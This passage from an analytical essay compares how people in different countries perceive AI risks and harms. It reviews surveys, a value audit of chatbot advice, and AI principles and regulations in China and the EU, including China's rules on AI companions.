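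The conflict with the cushion hypothesis is milder, since the hypothesis doesn't imply that family money makes people feel safer from a flood. But it predicts no difference for such risks, and Wu and Zhong found one in favour of the individualists. Individualism is also unlikely to be the only influence on how people deal with risk. *Risk Preferences Around the World*, which covers 53 countries, links attitudes to risk with economic conditions, individualism and uncertainty avoidance.

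### Worldviews within a country

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people's fears depend on the way of life they want to defend. They expected market societies such as the United States to welcome uncertainty as an opportunity, and more hierarchical ones to be cautious. But the students in Chicago were more cautious than those in Shanghai.

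The theory, known as the cultural theory of risk, has had more influence on research within countries. It holds that egalitarians fear technologies that give companies or officials more power, supporters of hierarchy fear whatever undermines order, and individualists fear regulation more than technology. An individualist here is someone who favours free markets and few rules, which is narrower than Hofstede's meaning. The theory therefore predicts that individualists worry less about AI than egalitarians do, which is again the reverse of the common claim.

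If worldviews shape fears, people who worry about one danger should tend to worry about certain others. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked for such links in a Pew survey of 5,255 American adults from August 2024. They used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups by the pattern of their answers, and found four groups. The largest, 43% of adults, was very concerned about most of the AI risks in the survey, such as impersonation, misuse of personal data and job loss. Another 29% were extremely concerned about nearly all of them. About 18% were somewhat concerned, and 11% had no strong concern and trusted AI more than the other groups did.

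The extremely concerned group also saw speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as more serious local problems than any other group, although the next group rated some of them almost as serious. Age, gender, education, income, race, party and region explained little about who belonged to which group, although men's odds of being in the least worried group rather than the largest one were about twice women's.

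Rafe and colleagues take the link between AI and driving as support for cultural theory, but their survey didn't ask about worldviews. General anxiety would produce the same link, and so would a habit of choosing the strongest answer on every scale. There is some sign of this habit, since within the four groups, answers to questions with the same response scale were more closely related than the method assumes. The researchers regard this as normal for data of this kind.

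The study is stronger evidence against relying on national scores. In the United States, a highly individualist country, 29% of people are extremely worried about AI and 11% are barely worried. A single national score can't explain that difference, which is at least as large as most of the differences between countries.

### How Germans and Chinese weigh risks and benefits

In the study by Brauner and colleagues, 52 Germans and 60 Chinese people each rated 15 statements about what AI might do within ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71. The statements included AI teaching students, deciding who gets a loan, and escaping human control. For each one, participants rated the risk to themselves, the benefit, and how good or bad the outcome would be overall. The researchers then calculated how strongly the ratings of risk and benefit predicted the overall judgment.

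| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk (−100% to +100%) | +18% | +4% |
| Average perceived benefit | +7% | +22% |
| Average overall judgment | −12% | +20% |
| Coefficient for risk | −0.337 | −0.463 |
| Coefficient for benefit | +0.715 | +0.484 |
| Predicted judgment when risk and benefit are neutral | −10% | +10% |

If the perceived risk of a statement goes up by 50 percentage points while its perceived benefit stays the same, the predicted overall judgment falls by about 17 points in Germany and 23 in China. If the benefit goes up by 50 points instead, the judgment rises by about 36 points in Germany and 24 in China. The German participants saw more risk and were more negative overall, but they gave less weight to risk and more to benefit than the Chinese participants did. These results fit poorly with the idea that Germans are wary of AI because their culture makes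 them especially sensitive to risk.

Most of the gap in overall judgment has little to do with how people weighed risks and benefits. If both groups rated a statement as neutral on risk and benefit, the Germans would still judge it at −10% and the Chinese at +10%. That difference of about 20 points is nearly two-thirds of the 32-point gap between the averages. Chinese participants seem to start from a more favourable view of AI, for reasons the questions about risk and benefit didn't measure. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in the government may be one of them.

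These numbers are rough. The standard errors of the two risk coefficients are 0.075 and 0.094, so the difference between the coefficients could easily be due to chance. Only about a dozen people in each country rated each statement. The researchers recruited participants through friends, family and colleagues, and most were young and well educated. They used nationality as a proxy for culture and did not measure anyone's individualism. They cite S. Wang (2025), who did include Hofstede's dimensions in a 20-country survey and found that age, gender and education were the main influences on how people saw AI.

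### When countries and individuals point in opposite directions

Even if a future survey found less worry in more collectivist countries, it would be an ecological fallacy to conclude that collectivist-minded people worry less. In the following invented figures, each country has 100 people.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Collectivist-minded people | 20 | 80 |
| How many of them worry about AI | 14 (70%) | 36 (45%) |
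| Everyone else | 80 | 20 |
| How many of them worry about AI | 48 (60%) | 7 (35%) |
| Total who worry | 62 | 43 |

Country B is far more collectivist than Country A, but fewer of its people worry about AI (43% compared with 62%). Yet within each country, collectivist-minded people are 10 percentage points more likely to worry than individualist-minded people. Something other than collectivism therefore makes people in B 25 points less likely to worry than people in A with the same outlook. B's economy may be growing faster, or its people may trust their regulators more.

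The ecological fallacy can lead to bad decisions. A minister in Country B who relied on the national pattern would try to reassure individualists, when collectivists are more likely to be worried. If Country A became as collectivist as B and nothing else changed, the number of worried people there would rise from 62 to 68.

To avoid the fallacy, researchers have to measure both outlook and worry in the same people, in many countries. Dong and colleagues used national scores for individualism, as did Rauchfleisch and colleagues. Hsee and Weber did measure their proposed cause, the number of people a student could borrow from, in the same students whose choices they studied, but those choices were about money.

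### Does the scale measure individualism?

Psychologists also disagree about whether the individualism scale is sound. *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Daphna Oyserman and colleagues, 2002) pooled questionnaire studies of individuals. European Americans were more individualistic and less collectivistic than other groups taken together. But they weren't more individualistic than African Americans or Latinos, or less collectivistic than Japanese or Korean people. Among the Asian groups, only Chinese participants were both much less individualistic and much more collectivistic than European Americans. On this evidence, researchers can't treat East Asia as a single collectivist bloc.

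In *Individualism* (2005), Ulrich Schimmack and colleagues defended the scale. Hofstede had corrected for the tendency of people in some countries to give high ratings to everything, but most of the studies that Oyserman and colleagues pooled had not. When Schimmack and colleagues made the correction in an international survey of students, the results agreed much better with Hofstede's scores.

Another defence is that Hofstede meant his scores to describe societies, so questionnaires about personal attitudes can't refute them. This is fair, but it also means the scores can't show why a particular person fears AI.

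In 2016 Vivian Vignoles and colleagues made a deeper criticism in *Beyond the 'east–west' dichotomy*. They surveyed students in 16 countries and adults in 33, and found seven separate ways of being independent or interdependent. One contrasts self-expression with harmony, and another contrasts self-reliance with dependence on others. Cultures combine these in different ways, so people may value harmony highly and still insist on making their own decisions, which a single score for collectivism can't show. They might, for example, avoid an argument with a colleague but strongly object to software that chooses their career. Vignoles nevertheless helped create the newer index of 102 countries and territories, which still compares societies on a single dimension but measures it with better data.

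The choice of index affects the conclusions about AI. In the survey by Dong and colleagues, Americans were much more afraid of AI than Japanese people were. Individualism could explain this difference if measured by Hofstede's scores, but not by the newer index, which rates the two countries as almost equally individualist. Inaccurate scores can also hide a real relationship, which may partly explain why fear did not correlate with Hofstede's measure of individualism.

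### Other explanations

China is collectivist, but its economy has also grown fast for decades, its people report high trust in government, and the state censors the media. Comparing China with Germany or the United States can't show which of these makes its people optimistic about AI. Adding other countries to the comparison helps a little.

Income and expected growth are plausible causes. People who have seen technology make their families richer may expect AI to do the same, while those who already have secure careers may mostly see what they could lose. Brauner and colleagues describe an eight-country survey by Kelley and colleagues (2021) in which worry was most common in Australia, Canada and the United States, and excitement in India, Brazil and Nigeria. South Korea is also a rich country, but its respondents mostly stressed how useful AI would be. Dong and colleagues found no significant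 correlation between fear and gross domestic product. But the size of an economy is a poor measure of whether people expect their own lives to improve, and asking them directly would be a better test.

Several studies that Brauner and colleagues cite link trust in government with a favourable view of AI. The polls by Poushter and colleagues partly fit this, since Indians trust their own country to regulate AI and worry little about it, while Greeks don't trust theirs and worry more. Japan doesn't fit, because people there are fairly calm about AI but don't have much trust in their own regulators. Trust may also be partly a result of optimism, since someone who expects AI to go well has less reason to doubt the people in charge of it.

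Familiarity with AI seems to matter less than one might expect. In Ge and colleagues' data, people who knew more about AI were slightly keener both to control it and to connect with it, but the differences between the cultural groups remained. Occupation may matter more. In the tweets about ChatGPT, users in jobs that rely on programming and mathematics joined the discussion early and were more positive, while those in writing jobs joined later and were more sceptical. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that the overall tone became more critical mainly because sceptics joined, and much less because early users changed their minds. A poll could therefore find a country enthusiastic about AI because many respondents were programmers.

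Under censorship, people may hear mostly good news about AI, or they may hear bad news and keep their opinions to themselves. Brauner and colleagues cite a Chinese study by Cui and Wu (2019) in which people who used the media more saw more benefits in AI, but not less risk. This fits heavy coverage of good news better than it fits suppression of warnings. Censorship can't explain why South Koreans are excited about AI or why Japanese people are calm about it, because both countries have a free press.

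Sampling is a problem for most of these comparisons. Dong and colleagues used an online panel and excluded anyone who failed an attention check, which probably left out many people with little education or poor internet access. The World Risk Poll has wider reach. In 2021 its interviewers spoke to around 1,000 people in most of the 121 countries and territories, by telephone or face to face, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Understanding the Poll*.

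Response style may explain some of the oddest results. Indians were among the most afraid of AI in the survey by Dong and colleagues, perhaps because of the same habit of agreeing with pollsters that may have raised their scores in the Ipsos poll. Japanese people gave low ratings for fear and nervousness and fairly low ones for excitement, as they would if they preferred to avoid strong answers. The Chinese results are harder to explain this way, because excitement was high and fear was low. Dong and colleagues note that researchers can convert their ratings into ranks, which removes much of the problem. Ranks can show whether Indians fear AI judges more than AI doctors, but not whether Indians fear AI more than Japanese people do.

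## Which harms count as harms, and to whom?

Measuring how much people worry about AI doesn't show what they are afraid of losing. It could be something of their own, such as their privacy or savings, or it could be their standing with other people, something their community holds sacred, or the order of society.

### Harms to the person

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested how much people want each of 11 principles that recur in published AI guidelines. Their 829 participants lived in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each imagined using AI for medical treatment, a loan application or education, and chose 11 times between two systems that each offered four of the principles. The combinations were random, as in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on regulation, so the researchers could estimate a weight for each principle. They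 set the weight of solidarity, which came last, at zero.

| Principle | What participants read, in brief | Weight overall | Weight in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Personal data is secure | 0.226 | 0.076 |
| Justice and fairness | No bias, and decisions are open to appeal | 0.176 | 0.141 |
| Transparency | Simple explanations of decisions | 0.155 | 0.126 |
| Trust | Predictable and reliable | 0.150 | 0.079 |
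| Non-maleficence | Safety first, no harm even by accident | 0.144 | 0.039 |
| Responsibility | Developers are liable for faults | 0.124 | 0.088 |
| Dignity | Respect for human rights | 0.077 | 0.041 |
| Beneficence | Improves well-being | 0.076 | 0.016 |
| Freedom and autonomy | Free expression, consent, no manipulation | 0.049 | −0.053 |
| Sustainability | Saves energy, protects nature | 0.016 | 0.014 |
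| Solidarity | Social cohesion, workers' rights, a safety net | 0 | 0.010 |

These preferences are modest. The model predicts that about 56% of people would choose a system that offers privacy over an otherwise identical one that offers solidarity.

Privacy seems to matter less to the Chinese participants than to participants overall, as Fung and Etienne would expect, though it still matters somewhat. Most of the Chinese weights are lower than the overall ones, which could mean that Chinese participants cared less or that they chose less consistently. Random answers would pull all the weights towards zero by about the same proportion, but the Chinese weights for fairness and transparency are about 80% of the overall ones, while the weight for privacy is a third and the weight for non-maleficence about a quarter. The experiment was about products that a patient, borrower or student might use,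 so it can't show whether people accept the state's access to their data.

Solidarity, the principle on the list closest to harmony, ranked tenth out of 11 in China. This is weak evidence against the idea that Chinese people see the harms of AI mainly as damage to society, because the description of solidarity combined social cohesion with workers' rights and a safety net. People choosing a system to treat their own illness also have little reason to think about any of these.

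The purpose of the AI mattered about as much as the participants' country. The weight given to non-maleficence was 0.150 higher when people imagined medical treatment, and 0.157 lower among Chinese participants. For loans, fairness ranked first. Carroll and colleagues also grouped participants by their pattern of choices. The largest group, at 47%, had no clear preference for any principle except responsibility, and Chinese participants were more likely than others to be in it. People in this group may trust someone else to deal with the ethics, or they may have got bored of reading bullet points over 11 rounds.

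*A cross-cultural examination of ethical issues in AI development* (Eryilmaz, 2026) asked 127 people in ten European countries and Turkey how far they agreed with 12 statements about AI. Norwegians agreed most strongly that AI degrades people's emotional experience, and Italians and Austrians least. Eryilmaz suggests that Norwegian individualism and concern for emotional autonomy may explain this. But the study reports significant differences between countries for five statements, and this is not one of them. It also had fewer than 12 participants per country on average, recruited mainly through a European association of computing societies, and didn't ask them to rank the harms.

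### Surveillance and public shame

Some harms reach a person through other people. A fine for jaywalking can stay private, but some authorities in China have used facial recognition to show jaywalkers on large roadside screens, where neighbours and colleagues may see them. *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with two other ways of watching traffic, using answers from 197 people in China, 201 in Europe and 203 in the United States.

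Each participant rated all three systems. With conventional cameras, human operators watch the footage. With AI cameras, software detects violations and passes information about the vehicle or pedestrian to officers. The third system also shows the offender's photo, name and identity number on a public screen. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "More systems like this should be used" from 1 to 7. The table shows average acceptance, adjusted for age and gender.

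| | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cameras | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI cameras | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI cameras with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

All three groups liked public shaming least, but they differed on whether it was acceptable. The Chinese average was well above the midpoint of 4, while the European and American averages were well below it. In China, shaming scored only about a quarter of a point lower than ordinary AI cameras, and the study reports no significant difference between shaming and conventional cameras.

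Wang and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist societies may see surveillance as a collective good, or that Chinese people are more used to AI in daily life. They tested neither idea. If collectivism made people favour surveillance in general, the Chinese participants should also have accepted conventional cameras more readily, but acceptance of those was almost the same in all three regions. Familiarity fits this result better, since all three have had conventional traffic cameras for decades.

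The study also measured perceived risk, with four questions about the processing of personal data, leaks, errors and misuse. Shaming scored 4.46 for risk in China, 5.44 in Europe and 5.37 in the United States. None of the questions mentioned humiliation, or how the offender's parent or child would feel on seeing the screen. A participant with that fear could only express it by rejecting the whole system, like the critic of the classroom cameras who worried about family dinners.

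The shaming system combined facial recognition, disclosure of identity and public display, so we can't tell which of the three participants disliked. The researchers recruited partly by asking participants to pass the survey on, and did not record participants' education. Their results are about shaming for traffic offences and may not apply to social scoring, which some laws ban.

### Family, religion and painful history

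An AI system can also offend a whole community without harming any particular member of it. Between September 2024 and January 2025, researchers at Google surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries about culture and generative AI, which produces text and images. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of respondents put religion or tradition among the three identities most important to their culture, making it the most common choice overall from a list of 19.

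Family came second, at 39%. Americans chose it most often (48%) and Indonesians and Japanese least often (18% each), which doesn't fit the usual picture of East and West. The low Indonesian figure doesn't mean that Indonesians care little about their families, because respondents could choose only three answers, and 74% of Indonesians chose ethnicity or tribe and 68% chose religion or tradition.

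The survey then asked whether any aspects of people's culture "should NEVER be represented in generative AI tools". The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon. It was 42% in the United Arab Emirates, 41% in Italy, 39% in India, 35% in Japan and Indonesia, 32% in the United States, and 28% in Brazil and South Korea. Between a fifth and just over a third of people were unsure, depending on the country.

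Those who said yes gave examples in their own words. Religion came up in every country. A Nigerian answered "prayers", and someone in Cameroon named language and ancestral libations (drinks poured out for the dead). Others cited history, such as slavery in the United States, Hitler in Germany and massacres in Indonesia. A Brazilian objected to commercial images of samba or Carnival taken out of context, and an Indian objected to stereotypes of India. One German didn't want AI to depict people at all, because there are so many fake images.

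These objections require different remedies. Better training data might satisfy the Indian respondent, who objected to a false picture, but not someone who thinks a machine should not produce prayers, because a perfect imitation could be worse than a clumsy one. Refusing to depict slavery or a massacre could spare some people pain, but it would also hinder teachers, as well as descendants who want others to remember. van Liemt and colleagues similarly recommend that developers forbid some sacred subjects and allow others only if the result is accurate.

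The samples were very uneven, although the researchers call them nationally representative. The Cameroonian sample had only 56 people, so its 43% is about 24 people and has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. All the Nigerian respondents were under 35, and 55% of the Americans were aged 18 to 24. The Indonesian sample had nobody between 25 and 34 and nobody over 44. Older people might well draw these lines differently, particularly around religion. The survey is useful for showing what kinds of things people want to protect, but the ranking of countries could easily change with better samples.

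### Social order and whose life comes first

Ideas about social order also affect whose injury people consider worse. The best-known attempt to measure this is the Moral Machine, an online game that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018. Players saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. The victims differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were crossing legally. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

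Most players wanted to save people rather than pets, more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their players' preferences and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster included Japan and Taiwan but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its players had a much weaker preference for saving the young. The Southern cluster, which included many Latin American countries, had a weaker preference for saving people over pets. Players in more individualist countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger number.

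A weaker preference for the young could reflect respect for elders. But culture was not the only influence on how players treated rank and rules. Players in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more between people of high and low status, and those in countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. Where the authorities don't enforce traffic rules, breaking them may not seem like much of an offence against social order.

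Critics objected to both the players and the question. The players were volunteers with internet access, and most were young, educated men. The game also gave them no way to say that the car should ignore personal characteristics. In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people the option to treat everyone equally, and most chose it when the people at risk differed in characteristics such as sex or status. The original results may therefore show whom people would sacrifice if forced to discriminate, rather than what they want a car to do. Hubert Etienne argued in 2021 that adding up votes cannot settle what a self-driving car ought to do.

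### One set of values in models used everywhere

A company that offers the same AI model worldwide has to make some decisions about harm for all its users. If the model treats pressure from relatives as a threat to a person's freedom, it may give unsuitable advice to users who see that pressure as part of a valued relationship.

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. In one dilemma, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child could take a job abroad, but their ageing parents need support. The dilemmas were in English or a local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India."

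Two other AI models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. From these scores, Jeripity Venkata subtracted each country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to a scale from 1 to 5. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the survey answers. The average gap was 0.76. It was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but −0.43 for Japan.

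The next table shows the two parts of each gap, calculated from the paper's detailed scores and averaged over the ten dilemmas. The gaps are rounded after subtraction.

| Country | Advice | Benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.7 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.5 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
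| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |

The advice for India was balanced on average, and the gap exists because India's benchmark is low on individualism. The advice for Japan was much more individualist, but Japan's benchmark is more individualist still. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models have learned an outdated stereotype of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan. The paper also describes the gap as largest for Nigeria and India, but by its own figures Russia and China have larger gaps than India.

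The headline results depend heavily on the benchmark, but four of its five question numbers do not match the questions in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Question number | Topic according to the audit | Topic in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion in life |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether more respect for authority would be good |
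| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

Either the numbers are wrong or the audit used the wrong data, and the scores suggest the latter. On "gender roles", Germany scores as more traditional than Russia or Mexico, which would be strange if the question was about gender but not if it was about confidence in universities. On "authority", China has the lowest possible score, as one might expect if the question was about confidence in the government. If so, the audit used Indians' trust in their universities as the benchmark for whether an Indian wife should keep her job.

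The conversion to a scale from 1 to 5 causes another problem. Japan's benchmark is 5.00, the maximum, for four of the ten dilemmas, so the advice for those four could never score as more individualist than the benchmark. Nigeria's benchmark for the same four is 1.00 or 1.09, so the advice could hardly score as less individualist. The audit describes 1 and 5 as the ends of the survey's own answer scale, but a country could average exactly 5 only if every respondent gave the same extreme answer. The scores probably show where countries stand relative to one another. If so, a 4 for a country doesn't mean the same thing as a 4 for a piece of advice, and it isn't clear what subtracting one from the other measures.

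The scores for the advice don't depend on the survey. Replies to the English dilemmas averaged 4.17 when no country was mentioned and about 3.8 when the user claimed to be from Nigeria, so the models adapted a little. One of the two scoring models also rated how much the replies promoted personal autonomy, and they averaged about 4.6 out of 5. This is better evidence that the models lean towards individual choice, but no readers from the ten countries checked the scores. The dilemmas may also encourage individualist advice. In one, a doctor has recommended therapy for severe anxiety and the user's family objects because of the shame. A reply that supports the doctor may count as individualist, although a collectivist might give the same advice.

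Even an accurate national average would be a poor standard for advice to one person. The woman in the first dilemma tells the model she doesn't want to give up her career. India's benchmark for her case is 1.00, so the models could close the gap only by giving her strongly collectivist advice, presumably to do as her husband's family wishes. Many Indians would disagree with that advice, and assuming that she isn't one of them would repeat the ecological fallacy. The average also can't show that the advice is right, just as votes in the Moral Machine can't settle whom a car should hit.

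The same advice may not suit everyone. An eldest child with ageing parents may see caring for them as part of a good life, and a model that treats this care only as an obstacle to a career would misunderstand the problem. The model could ask what the user wants for the family, or whether relatives could share the care, without making assumptions based on the user's country.

van Liemt and colleagues propose that models use different settings in different regions, so that they would be more likely to refuse a sensitive request where surveys show that people object to it. They also want religious and other communities to help define what is sacred. Local settings would avoid imposing one company's list on the world, but they could impose some people's list on their neighbours. In Nigeria, 34% of respondents said that AI should never represent some aspect of their culture, and 45% said there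 was no such aspect. If developers took "prayers" from the first group's answers and made it a national rule, a Nigerian pastor who wanted help with a prayer for a funeral would get a refusal.

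## How do national and regional AI principles express harmony and rights?

Between March and June 2019, expert groups in Japan, the European Union and China each published principles for AI. The Chinese principles begin with harmony and the European ones rest on fundamental rights, but they overlap. The Chinese clause on harmony includes respect for human rights, and one of the seven European requirements is the well-being of society and the environment. Fung and Etienne see opposing philosophies in the two texts, describing the Chinese one as focused on the community and the European one as focused on the individual. This contrast fits the texts imperfectly, and it fits the binding laws that China and the EU have passed since then even less well.

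### How much the texts have in common

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena sorted the contents of 84 documents into 11 principles, the same 11 that Carroll and colleagues later tested on the public. None appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, while 68 documents covered justice or fairness and only 6 mentioned solidarity. Harmony was not one of the 11 principles, so the count can't show how common it was.

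More than a third of the documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own. They stopped collecting documents in April 2019, so they missed the Chinese principles, which appeared two months later.

Fung and Etienne cite a smaller review from 2020, in which Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found eight themes across 36 influential documents and suggested that these might be the "normative core" of AI ethics. Fung and Etienne doubt this because they think people with different moral doctrines disagree about which questions to ask, so two governments can agree on a list of words but mean different things by them.

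A larger count, *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, covers 200 documents. Transparency and fairness were again among the most common principles, each appearing in at least three-quarters of the documents. About two-thirds of the documents came from North America and Western Europe, while Africa, South America and Oceania each supplied fewer than one in twenty. Newer texts have filled some of the gaps. DCO (2025) sets out principles for the Digital Cooperation Organization, whose members are mostly in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. The document attributes differences between national approaches to legal traditions, political priorities, economic demands and available resources, but doesn't list culture.

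### Harmony in China's 2019 principles

A committee of experts advising the Chinese government issued eight AI principles on 17 June 2019. *Translation* (2019), by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gives the first heading as "Harmony and friendliness". The official English version, from the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, gives it as "Harmony and Human-friendly".

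Under this heading, AI development should aim at the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and promote "human-machine harmony". It should also safeguard the security of society and respect human rights. The clause prohibits malicious uses. Its harmony is mainly between people and machines. It doesn't mention families, social roles or disagreement, so it has little in common with the harmony Li finds in the classical texts, which depends on tension between different elements. The seventh principle is closer to Li's idea. It calls for a broad international consensus on governing AI, but "with full respect for each country's principles and practices", so countries would cooperate while remaining different.

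Several of the other principles are about individuals. The fourth, on privacy, protects a person's "right to know and right to choose" and calls for ways to withdraw permission to use personal data. Under the sixth, developers should warn people of possible risks and set up a system that makes clear who is responsible. None of the eight specifies where an individual can complain or what compensation to expect.

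Fung and Etienne argue that China's idea of fairness concerns industries and regions, while Europe's concerns people who might suffer discrimination. But in DigiChina's translation, industries and regional disparities come under the third principle, on inclusivity and sharing. The fairness principle covers the protection of stakeholders' rights and interests, equality of opportunity, and the elimination of bias and discrimination. Fung and Etienne also write that China wants to eliminate discrimination only "as much as possible", but the translation contains no such qualification. Their case is stronger on privacy, because the fourth principle opposes the *illegal* collection and use of personal information, which leaves room for any collection the state has made legal.

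Two other Chinese texts use harmony differently. The Beijing AI Principles, published in May 2019 by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with universities and companies, contain 15 principles on research, use and governance. One says that developers should sufficiently respect human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights, and another covers informed consent. The governance principle "Harmony and Cooperation" calls for organisations and countries to work together to avoid a malicious AI race.

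Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who helped to draft the Beijing principles, had earlier proposed his own Harmonious AI Principles. He imagines a future society that people share with AI, so he gives people some responsibilities towards machines as well as the reverse. This is one scholar's proposal and goes well beyond government policy. It is also very different from the usual contrast between harmony and individual rights, because Zeng asks who belongs to the community.

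### From harmony to security

China's more recent guidance uses different language. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. None of the five headings on principles in the current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), mentions harmony. They cover caution and safety, flexible responses to risk, combining technology with management, international cooperation, and trustworthy uses that stay under control. The framework calls innovation the first priority, and its preface says that self-improving AI systems could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

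The first version warned that AI was threatening the social order by changing "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education", according to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Version 2.0, from September 2025, gave more detail about harm to workers and learners, describing a sharp fall in demand for traditional labour and a risk that people who rely on AI would lose their capacity for independent learning and creative work. It also covered terrorists' access to knowledge about weapons, emotional dependence on AI, and loss of human control. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the framework's five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, which depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

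The framework lists individual rights among the things to protect. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in an official Chinese newspaper, names threats to "national security, public interest, and individual rights", in that order. The order may not mean much in a single sentence, and Sheehan and Singer point out that version 2.0 of the framework lists nearly thirty risks without making clear which matter most to the Communist Party. China's binding rules suggest that politically sensitive content matters most, because controlling it has been their main purpose so far. Privacy, discrimination and employment have been secondary.

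The framework is guidance, so ignoring it isn't illegal, but it can still affect companies. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 as a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. TC260 has also turned parts of earlier versions into technical standards within months.

### China's rules on AI companions

Chinese AI policy protects relationships most clearly in a binding regulation on human-like AI services, which five agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. It covers AI that imitates a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a significant move beyond content control, but thought it might apply to virtually all chatbots. The final version excludes customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't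 involve this kind of interaction.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes article by article through the rules, which protect relationships, individuals and the state.

- **Relationships:** A company may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. It may not design a service to replace social contact, or offer children a virtual partner or relative. If a user seems suicidal, the company must contact the guardian or emergency contact whose details it collected at registration.
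- **Individuals:** Users can copy and delete their chat history, leave whenever they like and file complaints. With some legal exceptions, the company needs their consent to share conversations with others, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information.
- **The state:** Services may not produce content that endangers national security or violates "socialist core values", and training data must conform to these values too.

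The first group resembles the complaint about trust in the imaginary school with attention scores. The harm is partly to a user's friends and family, who never consented, so the user's own consent doesn't remove it. The EU's AI Act bans AI that manipulates people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Chinese rules include a similar ban, but they also treat damage to relationships as a harm in its own right.

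This doesn't show that the drafters had Confucian ideas in mind. The word "harmony" doesn't appear in any of the 32 articles in City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of China's rules, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 6 even encourages companies to expand companionship services for elderly people. California, in one of the world's most individualist countries, also regulates AI companions. Its law, which has applied since January 2026, requires companies to have a plan for responding to suicidal users and to remind children every three hours to take a break. China's rules require a reminder every two hours for users of any age.

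The two laws differ more in their remedies. Californians injured by a violation can sue the company for damages. The Chinese rules rely on officials, who can issue warnings, suspend a service, and impose fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) if someone's life or health has been harmed. For a large company, suspension would be a much greater threat than the fine.

### Rights and collective goods in Europe

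A group of experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines, which derive their principles from fundamental rights and treat respect for human dignity as the common foundation of those rights. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* lists the guidelines' seven requirements. People should keep control of AI systems, and someone should be accountable for the results. The systems should be safe and reliable, protect personal data, be transparent, treat people fairly, and benefit society and the environment. This last requirement, which also covers effects on democracy and people's social relationships, is not something that any one person can claim.

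The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar mixture. *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), part of a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI, repeats the Act's stated purpose almost word for word. The first aim is to improve the EU's internal market. The Act should also promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and protect health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law, and environmental protection". The last three are collective goods. A healthy democracy, for example, belongs to everyone and can decline even if no citizen loses the right to vote.

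The Act's best-known ban is on social scoring, whether by public authorities or companies. It applies to AI that evaluates people or groups over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to where the data came from. For example, a council could not refuse a child a nursery place because an AI system had given the parents a low score for their social media posts. A bank could still use someone's debts to estimate whether they are likely to repay a loan.

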